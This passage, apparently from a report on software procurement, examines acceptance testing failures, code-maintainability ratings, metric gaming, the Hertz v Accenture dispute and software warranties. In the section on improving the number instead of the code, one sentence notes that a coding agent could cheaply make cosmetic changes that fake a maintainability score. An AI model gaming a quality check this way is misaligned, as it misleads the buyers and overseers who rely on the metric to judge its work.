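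Pinsent Masons' *Rejecting Defective Software Has Its Limitations* (2003), a law firm's note on the case, attributes the result to Hedley's failure to follow the rejection procedure. Following the procedure is good practical advice, but the note slightly simplifies the judgment. Bowsher read the money-back clause as limiting only rejections made under the procedure, so Hedley's could still have rejected the software under the general law. To do that, it needed to give clear notice before it had gained any substantial benefit. It did not give clear notice, and it had already benefited substantially by using InterSet for 17 months when, as both sides had assumed in 1999, it could not have stayed in business without a new system.

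Hedley's also got no damages, because it could have had a refund if it had used the procedure. SAM's contract excluded almost all liability for damages, and Bowsher would have struck out those exclusions as unreasonable if SAM had not offered the money back.

Bowsher refused to let SAM charge maintenance fees for repairing defects that had been there on delivery, and CMS's *Exclusion and limitation clauses* reports that SAM won only a very small sum. Hedley's had agreed to a 30-day trial period, which ran over Christmas and New Year, and its staff had never used a mouse. Pinsent Masons advises buyers to negotiate a reasonable trial period.

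### Queensland Health: changing the test until the system passed

Unlike Hedley's, a small firm with no IT staff, the Queensland government had lawyers, professional testers and a written test plan, but it still accepted a payroll system that could not reliably pay people.

In December 2007 the Queensland government hired IBM to build administrative systems for several departments. The most urgent was a payroll system for Queensland Health, which employed about 78,000 people under very complicated pay rules. iTnews' *QLD Health payroll bungle to cost $1.25 billion* puts IBM's contract to replace the old system at A$6.19 million.

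The two sides never agreed on what the new system had to do. IBM counted a problem as a defect only if the system failed a requirement the state had given IBM. Officials thought they had bought a payroll system that paid people correctly, whatever the list of requirements included. IBM's traceability matrix might have settled the matter, but Queensland Health considered its list of requirements incomplete and refused to sign it. So Brett Cowan, who managed the final round of acceptance testing for an outside firm, ran realistic pay scenarios and checked whether the pay came out right. Chesterman, the retired judge who led the inquiry, concluded that testing against IBM's original list would have missed very many defects.

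Under the project's rules, the system could not enter or leave acceptance testing with an unresolved Severity 1 or 2 defect. It entered the third round in May 2009 with many Severity 2 defects. That month the project board agreed to disregard the severity labels and ask only whether each problem had to be fixed before launch. The round revealed 1,003 defects, 691 of them major.

In late July, days before a deadline for starting the next round, officials reported that Queensland Health, IBM and the state's technology agency had agreed to move some Severity 2 defects to Severity 3. They recorded no reason beyond the agreement. The fourth round began in September with 11 major defects still open, and testers found another 1,007 defects, including 14 showstoppers.

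IBM then gave notice that it could not meet its December date, partly because of the rule against Severity 2 defects. On 24 December the parties changed the contract to allow any number of Severity 2 defects, as long as there was a plan for managing them, and deemed the system to have passed. Cowan's final report, a month later, recorded 26 known defects of Severity 1 or 2.

IBM reasonably objected at the inquiry that raw defect counts mislead. Witnesses on both sides estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the reports were duplicates or false alarms. David Manfield, the inquiry's IT expert, thought reclassifying a defect was generally acceptable if the project documented the change and the board considered it, though he added that the defect still has to be fixed eventually. But the scale worried him, and he said of Cowan's report that he had not seen "such an unequivocal sign of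 distress in a project".

The system went live on 14 March 2010 and left many staff with the wrong pay or none. iTnews reports more than 35,000 payroll anomalies. Paying staff came to require about 1,000 people to process data. Chesterman cites an estimated cost of A$1.2 billion over eight years, or roughly A$74 per payslip for 78,000 people paid fortnightly. Not all of this is a deferred cost, since any payroll costs money to run and Chesterman accepted that problems outside the software contributed. But the state had little chance of recovering whatever share was IBM's fault, because it had settled its claims against the company.

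### Horizon: a narrower second test

Horizon is the computer system that the Post Office began installing in its British branches in 1999. Built by ICL Pathway, part of the Fujitsu group, it recorded transactions and sent each branch's accounts to the centre. Problems that might delay acceptance were called acceptance incidents. Computer Weekly reports that an expert witness at the later public inquiry singled out incident 376, which concerned the integrity of the accounting data.

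Before acceptance, the Post Office ran Horizon live in about 300 branches, where the subpostmasters in charge struggled to balance their accounts. Computer Weekly's *Post Office warned of Horizon software induced tragedy in 1999* quotes subpostmasters warning during the trials that "a tragedy was not far away".

In a letter included in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Acceptance Incident Forms re Receipts and Payments Mismatch*, the Post Office's programme director refused to lower an incident about training and helpdesk support from "high" severity. On 20 August 1999, the Post Office and its supplier signed an agreement recording that the system had not achieved acceptance and setting 24 September as the new target.

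The same agreement made the next test easier to pass. According to the recitals of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Second Supplemental Agreement* (1999), ICL Pathway had to resubmit only certain parts of the system, and the Post Office could raise only certain faults as acceptance incidents. Limiting a retest this way saves time and makes clear to the supplier what it still has to fix, but it also means that a serious fault outside the agreed list no longer blocks acceptance. The parties signed the second agreement on 24 September, the target date, and the rollout went ahead.

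Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* reports that more than 700 subpostmasters and branch workers were prosecuted between 1999 and 2014 after being blamed for shortfalls in their accounts. Computer errors had caused such shortfalls. The prosecutions depended on years of later decisions to trust the computer over the people using it, as well as on the acceptance test. Still, both companies knew before the rollout that the integrity of the accounts was in question.

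In July 2025 the inquiry published the first volume of its final report, which covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) shows that the government's dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations was last updated on 13 October 2026. The 1999 agreements and letters are evidence of what the two sides knew and settled, but are not the inquiry's findings on whether the Post Office should have accepted Horizon.

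### What functional tests cannot see

Even an honest test with fixed rules samples only a small part of what a system will do. Suppose a defect in the permit system affects one application in 10,000, and the city tests 500 applications typical of real use. The chance that at least one of them triggers the defect is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

If the city handles 20,000 applications a year, it should expect to meet the defect about twice a year after launch.

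A clean result is also weaker evidence than it seems. A system that gets 0.6% of applications wrong still has about a 5% chance of handling 500 in a row correctly, and at 20,000 applications a year it would make 120 wrong decisions or charge 120 wrong fees. Testers can improve their chances of catching errors by choosing cases they expect to cause problems, but this helps only with problems they can anticipate.

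A buyer replacing an older system can test the new one with a parallel run, in which both systems process the same real work and staff compare the results. The team running Queensland's payroll project decided early on against a full parallel run of the payroll, and did not revisit the decision when the defects piled up. A parallel run would have compared the new system's results with what people were actually being paid, without anyone having to agree on a list of requirements first. But it would have been expensive, and the old system also made mistakes.

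A specification can be wrong, and Hooper notes that most testing reveals nothing about the specification's quality until users try the system. If the city forgot to mention that charities pay half the fee, a system that charges them the full fee will still pass tests based on the specification.

Functional testing does not measure how hard the code will be to change. More test cases would have found more errors in the six systems that Jørgensen commissioned, but would not have shown how much more work it would take to extend some than others.

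### Accepting against a deadline

Buyers can reject a system only if they can manage without it for a while. By 2010 Queensland's officials had convinced themselves that they could not. The supplier of the old payroll system had stopped supporting it in 2008, and officials feared that it would collapse and leave everyone unpaid. One board member put the cost of further delay at A$1 million a month. iTnews' *QLD Govt contributed to payroll project 'death spiral'* reports Manfield's evidence that an immature system was being pushed through unsatisfactory testing to meet a deadline.

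Chesterman did not accept that the state had no choice. The risk of a collapse may have been high, but officials never seriously compared it with the risk that Cowan had described, or looked hard enough at ways to keep the old system going. The manager whose team supported the old system told the inquiry that the team would have carried on.

The state had also weakened its position well before the final tests. In 2008 its lawyers advised it to consider sending a formal notice of breach, but officials never did. At a meeting in January 2009, IBM's project head warned that a legal dispute would divert the company from the work. A senior official later told the inquiry that she believed IBM knew how hard it was for the state to refuse the company's requests for changes.

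An example with invented figures shows how this affects the quality a buyer receives. Suppose the contractor delivers the permit system in June, just as support for the city's old system ends, and repairs would take six months. Keeping the old system running at short notice would cost the city 40,000 a month, or 240,000 in all. The city will be tempted to accept the new system if its open defects would cost less than that, and a contractor that knows this has little reason to repair them first. If the city had arranged in advance an option to extend support for 10,000 a month, waiting would cost only 60,000, and the city could reject the system over any defects that would cost more than that.

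## Maintainability standards and independent code-quality certificates

The permit system could pass every acceptance test even if its code contained forty copies of the fee rule. If the city wants code that is cheap to change, it has to ask for it in the contract, in a form that someone other than its own programmers can check. Suppliers seem to meet such requests rarely. *Quality Requirements for Code* (2024), a paper on specifying maintainability, cites interviews at 11 companies which suggest that firms selling to other businesses often dismiss requirements the customer cannot see.

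The usual method is to require a minimum score from a tool that measures features of the source code that tend to make changes expensive. Maintainability as a whole is hard to prove, but a court can establish what the score is, because an expert who runs the same tool on the same version of the code should get the same number. It is less certain that the score reflects what the buyer will later pay.

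### From source code to stars

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 divides maintainability into five characteristics: analysability (how easily people can work out what the code does), modifiability, testability, reusability, and modularity (how far one part can be changed without affecting the others). Wijnmaalen, Chen and colleagues note in *The Relation between Software Maintainability and Issue Resolution Time* (2019) that the standard gives no direct way to measure any of them. The Software Improvement Group (SIG), a Dutch consultancy, provides a model for measuring them, which the German certification body TÜVIT checks.

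SIG's tool first measures eight properties of the code. In the table, a "unit" is the smallest piece of code that can run by itself, such as a function, and a "module" is a group of units, such as a file.

| Property | What the tool measures | Characteristics it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Amount of code, as the years of work needed to rewrite it | Analysability, testability |
| Duplication | Share of lines that also appear elsewhere | Analysability, modifiability |
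| Unit size | Lines in each unit | Analysability, reusability |
| Unit complexity | Number of independent paths through each unit | Modifiability, testability |
| Unit interfacing | Number of inputs each unit takes | Reusability |
| Module coupling | Calls each module receives from elsewhere | Modifiability, modularity |
| Component balance | How evenly the code is spread over the system's main parts | Analysability, modularity |
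| Component independence | How much of each main part has no direct links to the others | Testability, modularity |

The last column comes from expert opinion, not from data on maintenance bills.

The tool then compares each measurement with a benchmark of other systems. According to O'Reilly's *Appendix A. How SIG Measures Maintainability*, the best 5% of systems get five stars for a property, the next three groups of 30% get four, three and two stars, and the worst 5% get one. Software Improvement Group selects the benchmark systems from its collection of more than 18,000, according to its *Maintainability Model 2024 update*. Finally, the model averages the property ratings within each characteristic, then averages the five characteristic ratings to rate the whole system.

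Because the scale is relative, a four-star rating means that the code is tidier than most, but doesn't measure how much the code will cost to change. If most software were very badly written, a four-star system could still be expensive to change.

### Duplication, worked through

An early published version of the model counted a line as duplicated if it belonged to a passage of more than six lines that appeared word for word somewhere else, ignoring spacing. It set these limits:

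| Rating | Maximum share of duplicated lines |
|---|---|
| Five stars | 3% |
| Four stars | 5% |
| Three stars | 10% |
| Two stars | 20% |
| One star | No limit |

Suppose the quick build of the permit system has 30,000 lines, of which 4,200, or 14%, are duplicates. That earns two stars. The model also calculates fractions of a star. A share of 10% is on the border between three stars and two, so it scores 2.5, and a share of 20% scores 1.5. At 14%, the quick build is four tenths of the way from 10% to 20%, so it scores 2.1. If the careful build has the same number of lines but only 1,200 duplicates, its share is 4% and it scores 4.0.

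This difference of 1.9 stars almost disappears in the overall rating. Duplication is one of four properties under analysability and one of three under modifiability, and each characteristic makes up a fifth of the total. Its weight is therefore

(1/4 + 1/3)/5 ≈ 0.117,

and the quick build loses only about 0.22 of a star overall. A contract that sets a minimum for the overall rating alone lets the contractor make up for copied code with, say, short functions. The city can prevent this by setting a minimum for each property as well.

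A deeper problem is that the tool gives every duplicated line the same weight, while the city's costs depend on which lines it will need to change. If each of the forty copies of the fee rule has 12 lines, they total 480 lines, or 1.6% of the system. With no other duplication, the system would get five stars for this property, even though councils change fees often.

### Letters, counts and the 18F checklist

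TIOBE, another Dutch firm, has its own model for the same ISO characteristics. It uses five metrics and labels systems from A to F, and a system labeled C or better is eligible for a TÜVIT certificate. For example, TÜVIT (2024) certified a single release, R1.5.3, of Mobilithek, a product of the German company T-Systems. A city that wanted continuing assurance would have to repeat the assessment as the contractor changed the code, which is a reason to measure regularly during the work rather than rely on a single certificate at the end.

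ISO/IEC 5055, published in 2021, instead counts specific weaknesses in the code. Its maintainability list includes excessive complexity, duplicated code and modules that depend on each other in a circle. The standard also covers security, reliability and efficiency. A count gives the contractor a list of places to repair, whereas a star rating mainly shows how the system compares with others. But the standard sets no pass mark, and bigger systems naturally contain more weaknesses, so the contract has to specify an acceptable number for the system's size or ban the worst kinds. A buyer can use both approaches, and Software Improvement Group's *Supporting leading standards and regulations* lists ISO/IEC 5055 among the standards behind the company's own measurements.

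The US agency 18F suggested a simpler and more practical set of checks. It was a team of software specialists within the General Services Administration that helped other agencies buy and build software. Its contracting guide included a quality plan for officials to attach to a contract and apply at the end of each sprint, a work period of about two weeks. The main requirements that bear on deferred costs were:

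| Requirement | Standard in the plan | How the agency checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Automated tests run at least 90% of the code, and test it meaningfully | Automated tools and manual review |
| Documentation | The supplier documents the main functions and lists outside components and their licences | Manual review |
| Deployability | One command builds the system and installs it in a test environment | Automated tools and manual review |

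These requirements do more to reduce the cost of later changes than to measure it. Good automated tests also serve as regression tests for every later change. If one command builds the whole system, a new contractor does not need the previous contractor's staff to explain how to start it. The plan also called for consistent code style, security checks and access for disabled users.

The General Services Administration closed 18F in March 2025. Other buyers can still copy the plan, but they no longer have the team that helped agencies apply it. The manual reviews also require someone who can read code, and a small city may have no one who can.

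### Who checks the checker

An independent certificate is supposed to spare the city from relying on the contractor's word or on its own opinion, since the city has a stake in the result. The SIG arrangement achieves this only partly. TÜVIT licenses SIG's laboratory to evaluate software against criteria that SIG and TÜVIT issued together (TÜVIT, 2024), and SIG also sells software and advice for improving the results. TÜVIT's oversight and the automated tool limit how far these overlapping roles can distort a rating, but SIG is not a neutral standards body.

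Most of the room for judgement is in scoping, which means deciding which files to measure. Excluding a library that the contractor downloaded and will never edit is reasonable, but a contractor could also raise its rating by moving its own worst code into a folder labelled as a library. When Wijnmaalen and colleagues tried to repeat earlier measurements without the original scoping files, they measured one system, WebKit, at about a third of its original size and could not explain the gap. The city should therefore agree the scope with the evaluator before the contractor starts work.

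Few suppliers seem to have current certificates that they are willing to publish. On TÜV NORD's *List of maintainable IT products*, a payments system from the telecoms company Cosmote has a certificate valid until March 2027, but the Mobilithek certificate expired in February 2026 and two for the British firm TerraQuest expired in 2025. The list omits certificates whose holders have not approved publication. TÜV NORD's *List of Recognized Evaluation Bodies* shows SIG's recognition as valid until May 2027. It gives a date of 14 January 2025 for TIOBE, which suggests that TIOBE's recognition has lapsed. A buyer planning to require a certificate should check who will be able to issue one when the system is due.

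### Do the ratings predict cost?

The best-known evidence comes from Bijlsma and colleagues (2012), who compared SIG ratings with how long software projects took to resolve issues. They rated ten open-source systems, mostly written in Java, at 120 points in their history. For each point, they also rated how quickly the project resolved the issues it closed before the next point. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.64 for defects and 0.53 for enhancements, which is strong for software research.

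Wijnmaalen and colleagues repeated the analysis with SIG's 2018 model. They kept the original issue data and downloaded the old versions of the code again.

| Correlation with speed of resolution | 2012 study | 2019 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Overall maintainability, defects | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Overall maintainability, enhancements | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Unit size, defects | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Unit complexity, defects | 0.54 | 0.50 |
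| Module coupling, defects | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Modularity, defects | Not in the model | −0.30 |

For defects, the share of variation that the two ratings have in common (the squared correlation) fell from about 41% to 11%. According to the replication, the drop came mainly from modularity, which SIG had added to follow the new ISO standard. Projects that scored better on modularity resolved defects more slowly, which probably reflects how the model measures modularity more than it reflects modular design itself. A buyer might do better to set minimums for unit size and complexity, where the results held up, than to rely on the overall rating.

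Both studies measured how long issues stayed open, not how many hours anyone worked on them. A trivial defect can stay open for 200 days because nobody cares about it. Of the 120 data points, 22 are versions of one program, Checkstyle, so the sample is less informative than 120 separate programs would be. A well-run team may also write tidy code and answer users promptly without the tidy code causing the prompt answers.

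SIG's staff took part in both studies. Bijlsma, the first author of the original, and Chen worked on the replication as SIG employees. This is a reason for caution about the 2012 result, but it makes the replication more credible, because the replication weakened the evidence for SIG's own product. *Test Code Quality and Its Relation to Issue Handling Performance*, another study with SIG authors, used a similar model to rate the automated tests of 18 open-source systems. Projects with better tests resolved more issues, which gives some support to 18F's emphasis on testing.

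*Code Red* (2022) comes closer to measuring cost because it uses time in development. Across 30,737 files, it found that resolving an issue took 124% longer on average in low-quality code than in high-quality code, and that low-quality code had 15 times as many defects. The quality scores came from CodeScene, a company that one of the study's authors founded. Some files also do harder jobs than others. A file that calculates permit fees under six sets of exceptions will probably be complicated and slow to repair no matter who writes it, so the 124% does not measure how much time better workmanship would save.

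These studies make it likely that very low-rated code costs more to maintain. They do not show how much the city would save by requiring four stars instead of three, so a rating cannot replace the estimate of 60,000 a year in the permit example. They also do not test what happens when payment depends on the rating. A contractor would then have a reason to care about SIG's thresholds, unlike the open-source programmers whose code Bijlsma and colleagues measured.

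### Improving the number instead of the code

A bonus for a high rating encourages careful work only if faking the rating costs the contractor more than earning it. Suppose the city offers an extra 100,000 if the permit system gets four stars. The careful build costs the contractor an extra 80,000, leaving it 20,000 of the bonus. But if 30,000 of cosmetic changes can lift the quick build to four stars, the contractor keeps 70,000, and the city pays the bonus without getting the careful build.

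A contractor can sometimes fake a good maintainability score easily. If the tool looks for word-for-word copies, the contractor can rename a variable in each copy of the fee rule, and the tool will no longer report the duplication. This makes the code worse, because a programmer searching for the old text will no longer find all forty copies. A contractor can also split a long function into four fragments that make sense only when read together, or pack eight inputs into one container so that the tool counts only one. A coding agent could make such changes at very little cost.

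*Getting What You Measure* (Bouwers, Visser and van Deursen, 2012) uses the term "treating the metric" for changing software only to improve a number. The article, based partly on experience at SIG, describes three other mistakes: reading a number without its context, relying on a single metric, and collecting so many metrics that nobody uses them. Using more than one metric makes gaming harder, because splitting functions makes them shorter but may increase the number of inputs and calls. *You get what you measure*, from the software consultancy Xebia, also recommends complementary metrics and warns that tying bonuses and penalties to a target makes gaming more likely.

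Even an honest contractor can end up improving a metric without making the code easier to maintain. The standard measure of unit complexity is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. In *Making Software Metrics Useful*, Tempero and Ralph (2026) argue that a valid measure has to rank two pieces of code the same way a direct comparison would, and that cyclomatic complexity often fails to do so. For example, a function that turns a month's number into its name may have twelve paths but is easy to understand at a glance. The early SIG thresholds would class it as moderate risk, and a contractor might waste time rearranging it.

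Tempero and Ralph would keep the measure as one of several indicators and combine them by statistical methods such as factor analysis, which estimates an underlying quality from what the indicators have in common. SIG's model also uses several indicators, but it averages its eight properties, a method Tempero and Ralph specifically reject. In a contract, though, averaging has the advantage that both sides can work out exactly why a system failed.

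SIG recalibrates its thresholds every year. In 2017, a four-star system could have up to 24.3% of its code in units with a complexity above 5, and in 2018 the limit fell to 21.1%. Recalibration keeps the stars meaningful as software in the benchmark improves, and it removes some of the benefit if every supplier learns the same tricks, but it does not help the tool distinguish tidy code from code made to look tidy. It can also cause disputes. A system with 22% of its code in such units would have met the 2017 limit and missed the 2018 one without any change, so the contract should name the version of the model.

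Human review is the better defence against cosmetic changes, because a competent reader will notice forty near-identical copies whatever the variables are called. NASA's software rules combine review with measurement. They set a complexity limit of 15 for safety-critical components, but a project can exceed it if someone reviews the case and records a justification, which would take a minute for the month-name function.

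The city could also test maintainability directly. Before acceptance, it could pay an outside programmer to make a small, typical change that the contractor has not seen, such as halving the fee for charities, and record how long it takes. Estimates for extending Jørgensen's six builds varied widely, which suggests that such a test might be informative. One change covers only part of the system, and the time depends on who makes it, so the result would be weak grounds for a large penalty. But the contractor cannot easily fake the result, and it measures programming time, which the city will pay for whenever it needs a change.

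### Hertz v Accenture

In 2016 the car-rental company Hertz decided to replace its website and mobile apps and hired the consultancy Accenture. Accenture missed the December 2017 launch date and two later ones, and in 2018 Hertz replaced it with another supplier, having paid more than $32 million. Hertz sued in April 2019. When ruling on Accenture's motion to dismiss, the judge had to presume Hertz's allegations true, so the order's account of the project is Hertz's version and not a finding by the court (Pauley, 2019, *Hertz Corporation v. Accenture LLP*).

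Hertz alleged that Accenture's Java code "displayed poor logic" and was "difficult to maintain". It also alleged that the developers ran only selected tests, which tended to hide poor work, and "commented out" parts of the code so that the computer skipped them during testing. If the developers did comment out code, that was a cruder way to pass a test than any of the cosmetic changes above.

In the complaint, which the law firm Pasha Law quotes, Hertz also accuses Accenture of disregarding a requirement that the code be extensible. Hertz wanted a common core that it could reuse for its other brands, and said that Accenture wrote code only for the Hertz brand in North America. It also complained that Accenture delivered a design guide as a PDF when Hertz had asked for an interactive document that it could update. Hertz could have tested whether the code would work for other brands by requiring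 Accenture to add a second brand early in the project without changing the shared code. A star rating would not have shown this, because a system can have short, simple functions and still assume throughout that there is only one brand.

According to Belden, of the consultancy UpperEdge, Accenture said in its defence that the contract paid for time and materials, limited its warranty to what the contract defined, and set no minimum experience for staff. It also said that Hertz was responsible for some of the connections to other systems, for user acceptance testing and for supplying the website's content. On testing, it replied that Hertz had given no specific examples. Marketing-Interactive, a trade news site, reports that Accenture also pointed to changes in the scope of the work and denied failing to provide any service within that scope.

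Pauley dismissed Hertz's claim that Accenture had broken Florida's law against deceptive business practices. He held that phrases such as "the best talent in the world" in a sales presentation were puffery, boasts that no reasonable buyer would take as fact. The allegations about testing failed because Hertz did not specify what Accenture had told it about the tests. A buyer that wants to rely on a supplier's testing should therefore get a written statement of which tests the supplier ran, on which version of the code, and with what results.

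The breach-of-contract claim continued, and Pauley left open whether the contract limited the damages. UpperEdge's *5 New Significant Developments in the Hertz vs. Accenture Case* gives a timetable with expert evidence followed by a pre-trial conference on 29 May 2020. The case was still open on 2 April, when Pauley (2020), in *Hertz Corporation v. Accenture LLP*, rescheduled a telephone conference. It is unclear how the contract claim ended, and there appears to be no published ruling on whether the code was hard to maintain or extend.

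## Warranty periods, hidden defects and money held back

Acceptance tests and code ratings can only deal with problems found before the city takes over the software, so a warranty covers defects that turn up later. During an agreed warranty period, the contractor has to correct these defects at its own expense. The city can also hold back part of the price until the period ends, which gives the contractor a reason to respond when the city reports a defect.

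### What the contractor promises

Contractors usually promise that software will match a document, such as the specification or the user manual, in all important respects. They rarely promise that it will have no defects. So if the city left the charity discount out of its specification, it will have to pay for the correction.

The warranty period may start at delivery, at acceptance or when the system goes live, and it often lasts between 30 days and a year. If the city takes four months to install the system and move its old records across, a 90-day warranty that starts at delivery will end before any clerk has used the system.

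Before the warranty period ends, the buyer normally has to send written notice describing the defect. The contract often makes repair or replacement the "sole remedy", so the buyer cannot claim its money back or sue for its losses. In a New York case, the software firm SunGard went further and argued that its customer Traditum was entitled only to an attempt to correct the errors, not to a refund. A buyer should therefore ask for a deadline for each repair, and for a refund if the repair fails.

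Warranties also exclude some causes of failure, typically misuse, other firms' products and changes the buyer made to the code. A contractor can hardly guarantee code that someone else has rewritten. But if any change ends the warranty, the city's own programmers cannot change the system for a year without losing it, and the city becomes more dependent on the supplier. Excluding only defects that the buyer's changes caused avoids this problem. The two sides can usually settle whether a change caused a defect by checking whether the original version fails in the same way.

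Most contracts cap the supplier's total liability, often at the contract price, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Such a cap can cover little of the buyer's costs. In Queensland, IBM's contract to replace the old payroll system was worth only about half of one percent of the estimated cost of the payroll system that followed.

### A warranty that ended before launch

In July 2009 Samia Companies, a large property manager in Boston, licensed ten programs from a firm that later became MRI Software. The supplier promised that the programs would match their documentation for 30 days after delivery. If Samia gave notice of a failure within that period, the supplier would repair or replace the faulty part, and Samia had no other remedy. "Delivery" meant the earliest date on which the supplier handed over the programs, shipped them or made them available to download.

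In *Samia Companies LLC v. MRI Software LLC* (2014), federal judge Gorton held that delivery took place in September 2009, when installation began. Samia did not go live until March 2010, at least four months after the warranty had expired, so the warranty did not cover any defect that appeared only in daily use.

Samia noticed the fault that caused most of the trouble at the start of installation, though. The software could not handle a tax form that Samia had to send to some tenants. Samia complained, insisted that a salesperson had promised this function, and refused the supplier's offer to add it for $9,000. But it never sent a written notice listing the faults within the 30 days. Samia argued in court that software without the promised functions had never been delivered. Gorton rejected this, because a supplier can deliver something that fails to match the contract, and the buyer then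 has to reject it or use the warranty. Samia had done neither and had used the software for five years.

Samia lost a second claim in much the same way. It had 30 days to test custom work it received in April 2010, but it hired an outside consultant to correct the faults and didn't notify MRI. The only claim left for trial was that the salesperson had carelessly misdescribed the software before the sale.

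Mass Law Blog's *A Contractual Acceptance Period is a Vendor's Best Friend* (2014), a lawyer's comment on the case, advises suppliers that a short warranty can serve the same purpose as an acceptance clause. The buyer may therefore have the same 30 days for both acceptance testing and warranty claims.

Courts do not always enforce such terms. Holland & Knight (2018) describe a dispute between Prairie River and the software firm Procura, whose warranty required notice of defects within 90 days of the licence taking effect. Procura's software was not installed until long after that. In an early ruling that did not decide the case, the court let Prairie River go on with its claim that the deadline was unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. The city would do better to start its warranty when the permit system goes live and make it long enough to cover the January renewals.

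### Why a warranty might improve the software

A contractor that has to repair its own defects for a year saves money by leaving fewer of them in the code. Without a warranty, the contractor pays nothing for a defect that gets through the acceptance test, though its reputation may suffer.

Buyers may also learn something about bidders from the warranties they offer, since a contractor that writes reliable code can offer a long one more cheaply. Suppose repairing defects would cost the contractor 25,000 a year for the quick build and 10,000 for the careful build. A three-year warranty then costs the quick contractor 75,000 and the careful one 30,000. But the quick contractor also saved 80,000 on the build, so it can offer the same warranty, pay the extra 45,000 for repairs and still come out 35,000 ahead. A long warranty is therefore better evidence of skill than of effort. The cheapest provider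 in Jørgensen's experiment wrote the best code of the six, and would have kept all the savings from having fewer defects to repair.

The third function of a warranty is insurance. A single fault that costs 60,000 to repair could wreck a small city's IT budget, while a contractor with thirty systems under warranty can expect a few such faults and spread their cost over all its prices. If the contractor has five employees and the buyer is a national government, the buyer can bear the cost more easily. A warranty also gives the buyer no protection if the contractor goes bankrupt.

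Buyers pay for a warranty in the price, and it isn't always worth having. The US Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules (DFARS) requires officials to get approval from the head of their contracting office before they use a warranty for software that isn't part of a weapons system (*Conformity, acceptance, and warranty of computer software and computer software documentation*). Under the same rule, they must also refuse software that fails to meet the contract. Refusing it is the cheaper protection when a test can find the fault.

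Like other insurance, a warranty can also make the buyer less careful. A city with a generous warranty might skimp on acceptance tests, train its clerks badly or put off installing updates, because the contractor will have to fix the resulting problems. Economists call this double moral hazard. Each side's care affects the outcome, neither can fully observe the other's, and shifting the cost of failure onto one gives the other less reason to be careful. No division of the cost gives both sides the full incentive. The notice deadlines and exclusions that frustrate buyers are partly a response to this problem, although a limit of 30 days from delivery is much stricter than the problem justifies.

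### Faults that take years to appear

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published a study of how often individual faults in the company's large software products caused trouble for customers. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) calls the data set tiny, but notes that it is one of the few public ones to record how much customers used the software. IBM had that information because it charged by machine usage.

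Faults differed widely in how often they caused errors. About a third caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running time, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). A supplier with 5,000 customers running the software all day would hear of such a fault about once a year, but a city with the only copy of its permit system would probably never see it. Fenton and Neil (1999) point out in *Software metrics* that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures.

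If a fault strikes at random, at a steady average rate of once every *m* years, the chance that it appears at least once in *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

For a single installation, that gives:

| How often the fault strikes, on average | Chance it appears within 90 days | Within one year | Within eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 39% | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| Once in 2 years | 12% | 39% | 98% |
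| Once in 20 years | 1% | 5% | 33% |
| Once in 5,000 years | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.16% |

A 90-day warranty is least useful against faults that each cause a failure every year or two. The city will almost certainly encounter them during the system's life, but usually after the warranty has ended. A single very rare fault hardly matters, but a large system may contain many of them. A thousand faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years would together cause one every five years on average, probably from a different fault each time.

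Each extension of a warranty helps less than the one before, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a command and control system that had failed 40 times after 6,380 units of running time and could then be expected to run for about 289 more units before failing again. After 74,364 units and 130 failures, the expected time to the next failure was about 1,054 units. Total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold.

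These calculations also assume that each repair works. A repair can introduce a new fault, so the contract should give the repaired part a fresh warranty period. Otherwise, a repair made on day 89 of a 90-day warranty has one day of cover.

### How long a warranty the permit system would need

Of the 60,000 a year that the careful build saves the city, only 15,000 comes from repairing fewer defects. If a warranty moves the whole of this repair cost onto the contractor, the contractor saves 15,000 for each year that the warranty lasts, and the careful build repays its extra cost of 80,000 after

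80,000 / 15,000 ≈ 5.3 years.

With future savings discounted at 3.5%, it takes six years. Under a one-year warranty, the contractor would spend 80,000 to save 15,000, so it would still choose the quick build. It might do a little more testing if that prevented the defects most likely to appear in the first year.

Assuming a flat saving of 15,000 a year somewhat understates the effect of a warranty, because frequent faults appear early. If the saving on repairs still totals 120,000 over eight years but shrinks by 30% each year, it starts at about 38,000, and the contractor recovers the cost of the extra care in a little under three years of warranty. But three years would be a long warranty for custom software, and by the end of it the city would have changed the code often enough for the two sides to argue about who caused each defect. After the warranty, buyers usually pay for support, which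 gives the contractor quite different incentives.

The other 45,000 is the cost of changing the software, which no ordinary warranty covers. When the council changes the fee rule, finding all forty copies is new work, not the repair of a defect. The contractor has a slight incentive to keep the code tidy, because its own staff must make repairs during the warranty period, but that incentive is worth far less than 45,000 a year.

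### Holding back part of the price

The city could also hold back some of the payment. A 10% retention on the permit system would be 100,000, which is more than the 80,000 that careful work costs. That looks large enough to persuade the contractor to work carefully, but it depends on what the contractor has to do to get the money.

If the city releases the money on a fixed date, whatever has happened, the contractor has simply lent it to the city. At 3.5% interest, waiting a year for 100,000 costs the contractor about 3,500, which it can add to its bid.

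If the city releases the money once the contractor has repaired every defect reported in the first year, the contractor will make the repairs. But it can still deliver the quick build, spend an additional 15,000 on repairs and collect its 100,000. The retention makes the warranty more credible but doesn't add to what it covers.

The city might instead release the money only if the code is easy to change. That would tie payment to the right quality, but the parties would again be arguing over something they can't verify, now with 100,000 at stake.

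A condition that an outsider can check might work better, such as the trial change by an outside programmer described earlier, with an agreed limit on the hours. Such a test will sometimes give the wrong answer. Let *R* be the retention, *q* the chance that the quick build fails the test and *c* the chance that the careful build does. The contractor gains from building carefully only if

*R* × (*q* − *c*) > 80,000.

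With 100,000 held back, the contractor earns more from the careful build only if the quick one is more than 80 percentage points likelier to fail. A gap that large is unlikely for one small change made by one programmer. Holding back 200,000 would reduce the required gap to 40 points, but an honest contractor would then have more to lose from bad luck and would raise its price to allow for that.

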